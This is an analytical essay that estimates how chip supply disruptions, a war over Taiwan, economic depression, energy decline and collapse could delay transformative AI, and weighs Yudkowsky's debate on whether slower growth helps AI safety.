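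Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, list societal collapse among the things that could slow AI down, along with an end to Moore's law and a shortage of easy discoveries. They describe collapse as a period in which scientific progress essentially stalls, which means r = 0. This leaves out the work of regaining what people lost and the possibility that they never regain it, which would make the delay infinite. Even a tiny chance of this makes the average delay infinite, so it is more useful to ask how likely transformative AI is by a given date.

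### How the supply of chips affects the pace

The best available basis for estimating r comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the "time horizon" devised by METR, a group that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model starts from two equations:

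Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing used for training, and A measures how much better algorithms have made that computing go. E is the computing used for experiments. The second equation means that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that, if β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles down to growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments keep their shares of total computing, then:

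growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. They take γ to have been roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, because the time horizon and computing both grew at steady rates. So r is the growth rate of computing divided by its normal growth rate, and if the growth rate of computing halves, r halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with computing in nearly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. It levelled off a little for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

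They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In this scenario, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time are delayed by seven years, because more of the progress they need falls in the slow period. These delays are probably too long, because the study assumed that the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, while METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. With faster progress, AI would reach more milestones before the slowdown begins.

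In the model, progress slows by a factor of about four if AI's power supply stops growing, compared with 1.4 to 2.7 in the earlier calculations. Using the same inputs, computing normally grows about 2.9-fold a year (2.2 × 1.3), but with fixed power it grows only 1.3-fold, as chips improve. The ratio of the growth rates is ln 1.3 / ln 2.9, or about 0.25. The slowdown is larger than in the earlier calculations because the model has algorithmic progress slowing as much as computing growth.

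That result depends on algorithmic progress being limited by a shortage of computing rather than of good researchers. If AI systems became able to improve algorithms quickly on a fixed stock of chips (a "software-only singularity"), r could stay high even with every chip factory closed. The model assumes this can't happen, and whether it can is probably the largest uncertainty in any estimate of r.

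### Single suppliers and a war over Taiwan

Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A shortage of one chemical can stop production. Suppose a factory kept no stocks and each of 500 chemicals was missing on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. The factory would have all 500 on only 61% of days (0.999^500).

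For many of the steps there are few suppliers to turn to. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal firms:

| | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
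|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production, by country | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Competition among AI companies is therefore weak evidence that the industry is robust, because they all depend on the same few suppliers. Akimitsu adds that a higher price for one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the finished product. The danger is losing the input altogether. Chipmakers could outbid other users of helium in 2026, but if the only maker of a machine closes, they have no other supplier to buy it from.

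The concentration is mostly due to where companies and governments built factories, and has little to do with geology. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, which are common, and silicon comes from quartz. Other countries could produce both, given time and money. This is encouraging for recovery after a setback, since people can replace a refinery but not an exhausted deposit.

The most discussed threat is a war between China and Taiwan, which had 92% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity in 2019. Such a war could start for reasons unrelated to energy, although scarcity could make wars more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ways the chip factories could stop. Either side might sabotage them, or they might burn down by accident. Engineers might refuse to work for an occupier, foreign suppliers might withhold parts, or toolmakers might disable the software remotely.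 Even the threat of war could stop investors from building new factories.

Production would shift to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's factories abroad, but this would take years. Those plants would have no spare capacity, and engineers would have to adapt each chip's design to the new factory's process and then learn to make it with few defects.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, cites two estimates of the recovery time. In one, other firms take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world production of microprocessors stays at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

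The growth model can convert these into delays. If computing normally grows 2.9-fold a year, new chips add 1.9 times the existing stock each year. With a tenth of the usual deliveries, the stock grows by only 19%, and r, the pace of AI progress relative to normal, is ln 1.19 / ln 2.9, or a little under 0.2. AI progress therefore slows by more than 80%. With half the usual deliveries, r is about 0.6, so progress slows by about 40%.

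| | r | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in 20 months | 0.2 | 1.3 years |
| Two bad years, then two of partial recovery | 0.2, then 0.6 | 2.4 years |
| Recovery in 15 years | 0.2 | 12 years |

The middle row seems most plausible for a war confined to the region, because the companies that make the tools and many of the chemicals are elsewhere. Some of the delay might also be made up later. If AI companies eventually installed all the chips they had planned to buy, progress would be faster than normal until they caught up.

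The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a full war over Taiwan would cost the world $10 trillion, and a blockade $2.7 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity. The cost of a full war would be close to a tenth of annual world output, so a chip shortage would probably come with a deep recession, and even profitable companies might struggle to pay for new factories.

### What would outlast the factories

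If chip production stopped everywhere, AI companies would still have their existing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, says AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones are much better, so in a shortage they would probably keep their old chips longer.

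Rapid growth in chip purchases would help at first, because most of the chips companies owned would be fairly new. Suppose purchases have doubled every year and each chip works for exactly five years. Just over half the chips are then less than a year old. If the factories closed, 97% of the chips would still be working after one year, 77% after three and 52% after four. The rest would all fail in the fifth year, so the supply would look safe for most of the time available to replace it.

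Trained models are easier to preserve. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Somebody would have to copy them to a new drive every few years, because drives fail too. Research papers take up far less room. But companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so a disaster could destroy every copy of those models while older, public ones survived in thousands of places.

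Running a model saved on a hard drive requires chips with enough memory to hold its weights. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In a depression or a regional war, surviving weights would keep r from going negative, because nobody would have to repeat the training. After a collapse, the weights would be useless until somebody could make chips again, except for those of small models that run on a salvaged laptop.

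Skilled people are probably the weakest point. The Taiwan essay reports that much of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers' expertise, some of which only a few individuals have. A war could kill or scatter these engineers in months. A long depression would erode their expertise more slowly, by leaving no jobs for the people who should have learned from them. Soros's grants in Russia showed that keeping scientists at work costs little, but a process engineer can't stay in practice without a factory.

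### Whether states would give AI priority

A poorer government might well protect AI, as Cuba protected its vaccine laboratories and North Korea its missiles, and it would have a military reason to do so. But if its foreign suppliers were all in trouble at once, the lack of a single chemical could still push r towards zero, even if the government reserved electricity, diesel and engineers for AI.

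Rivals might also use force against each other's programmes. Lawfare suggests that China's leaders might look for ways to slow the United States down if they believed it was close to a breakthrough and their own efforts were falling short. The Taiwan essay describes a scenario in which leaders recognise AI's importance in the middle of a war and respond with secret crash programmes and attacks on data centres. That could raise or lower r, depending on whether the spending or the attacks had more effect.

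### Forecasts set against a slow decline

The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the forecasters who expect powerful AI soonest. According to the Taiwan essay, some of these researchers now give median dates in the 2030s for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), though they still see a substantial chance of it before 2030. Transformative AI could come before superintelligence.

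*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, is 2047. The panel's definition is demanding, as the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

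Forecasters often leave out wars and depressions. The Taiwan essay criticises the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts for not mentioning a possible conflict over Taiwan. Whitfill and colleagues take OpenAI's spending plans as given. The Forecasting Research Institute's 80% should account for every reason AGI might fail to arrive, but its date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are unusual in giving odds for each kind of disruption. They estimate a 30% chance that war delays transformative AGI past 2043, a 10% chance that pandemics do and a 5% chance that a depression does. The chance of avoiding all three delays is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 60%. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower these estimates substantially. They put the overall chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Removing all three risks would raise it only to about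 0.7%, because they are much more pessimistic about the cost of running such systems.

None of these forecasts considers a slow decline in energy supply. To illustrate its effect, suppose that the pace of AI progress falls by a fixed percentage every year from the start of 2027. A fall of 0.7% a year matches the loss of total energy if oil output drops by 3% a year and nothing replaces it. A fall of 3% matches the loss if all energy declines as fast as oil. A fall of 8% is roughly the rate at which oil output would decline if investment stopped.

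| Arrival without decline | Delay if the pace falls 0.7% a year | 3% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | 2 weeks | 2 months | 5 months |
| Start of 2035 | 3 months | 14 months | 5 years |
| Start of 2050 | 2 years | 17 years | never |

"Never" appears because if the pace of progress shrinks by 8% every year, total future progress never exceeds about 12 years' worth at the normal pace. At 3%, the limit is about 33 years' worth. Someone who expects both a steep energy decline and slow AI progress can therefore consistently believe that transformative AI will never arrive. But for someone who expects it within ten years, even an implausibly fast decline makes little difference. The two sides of the energy debate may therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress.

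The table assumes that AI slows in step with energy, but it could slow less or more. AI uses so little of the world's energy that companies could keep growing for some years by taking a larger share of a shrinking total. But if governments or lenders refused them a larger share, AI's power supply would stop growing at once. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, r would then drop to about a quarter. Progress that would have taken eight years would take 32, delaying an arrival in 2035 to 2059.

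### Whether a delay would help

Some people who worry about AI would welcome a delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013) that slow growth might be good news. He saw a race between "friendly" AI, which would keep humane goals as it improved itself, and unfriendly AI, which would not. He thought friendly AI needed a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers could not speed it up much. In his view, work on unfriendly AI was easier to divide among many teams and gained more from raw computing power. Growth funds more teams and more computers, so it would mostly help unfriendly AI.

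As a made-up example, suppose unfriendly AI takes 40 units of research, the world does one unit in the first year, and research grows with the economy. Unfriendly AI would then arrive after about 24 years at 4% growth, or about 34 years at 1%. If friendly AI takes 30 years of consecutive steps at any level of funding, it would arrive after unfriendly AI at 4% growth but before it at 1%.

Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should pass up chances to help the economy grow. He did not propose wrecking it, and he thought that deliberate attempts would have tiny effects and that many would be risky. In a discussion of *Existential risk and economic growth*, a reader cites Wei Dai's simpler argument that safe AI is harder to build and currently gets less effort, so slower growth gives it more time.

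Several readers of Yudkowsky's post doubted that safety research was so hard to divide up. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks sequential. Another noted that safety research has very little money compared with chip research, so extra funding might help safety more. If a slowdown reduced both kinds of work in proportion, it would delay transformative AI without changing whether the safety work was finished first.

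Another critic objected that the argument depends on a long list of claims, and gave less than a 1% chance that all of them are true. Yudkowsky replied that one can make almost any event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, which multiplies ten probabilities, although they argue that their steps are general enough to cover the alternatives.

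Slower economic growth may not slow AI. Research is such a small part of the economy that other influences on it can easily outweigh growth. As one reader observed, a cold war between the United States and China would reduce growth but speed up research with military uses. Chips also improved quickly during the weak economy of the 1970s.

The more serious reply is that a poorer world might handle AI worse. People who have lost income may accept more technological risk to restore growth, and may be less willing to fund or listen to those who urge caution. One reader wanted AGI to arrive in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and feared that long stagnation would make people bitter. Another warned that low growth is destabilising while billions are poor, and that existing weapons could end the race to AGI before anyone reached it.

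*The great energy descent (short version)* supports both sides of this dispute. It says that a decline could be beneficial if it prevents AGI, but it also expects economic crises to reduce trust and make it harder to cooperate and plan for the long term, which people would need to do to make good use of the extra time.

The kind of setback probably matters more than its length. A chip shortage that left existing data centres running would be one of the better cases. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models, which could continue while companies were unable to train much larger ones. The danger would come when chip production recovered, because companies could suddenly test several years of accumulated ideas, and progress might be faster than before the shortage.

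A depression would be less favourable. Safety researchers who depend on donors could lose their backers, as the independent inventors of the 1930s did, while capability research would lose less funding because it earns money. A war would be worse still because, according to the Taiwan essay, an AI programme run for military advantage would leave little room for safety research or agreements between rivals.

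Collapse would remove the danger from AI for as long as industry was gone, but it would kill an enormous number of people. One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that a world stuck with Roman technology would never have to worry about unfriendly AI, but that this would not make being stuck there good. If the survivors recovered, they would face the same problem again, probably without the people who had worked on it and perhaps without their papers. If they never recovered, they would also lose whatever good a safe AI could have done.
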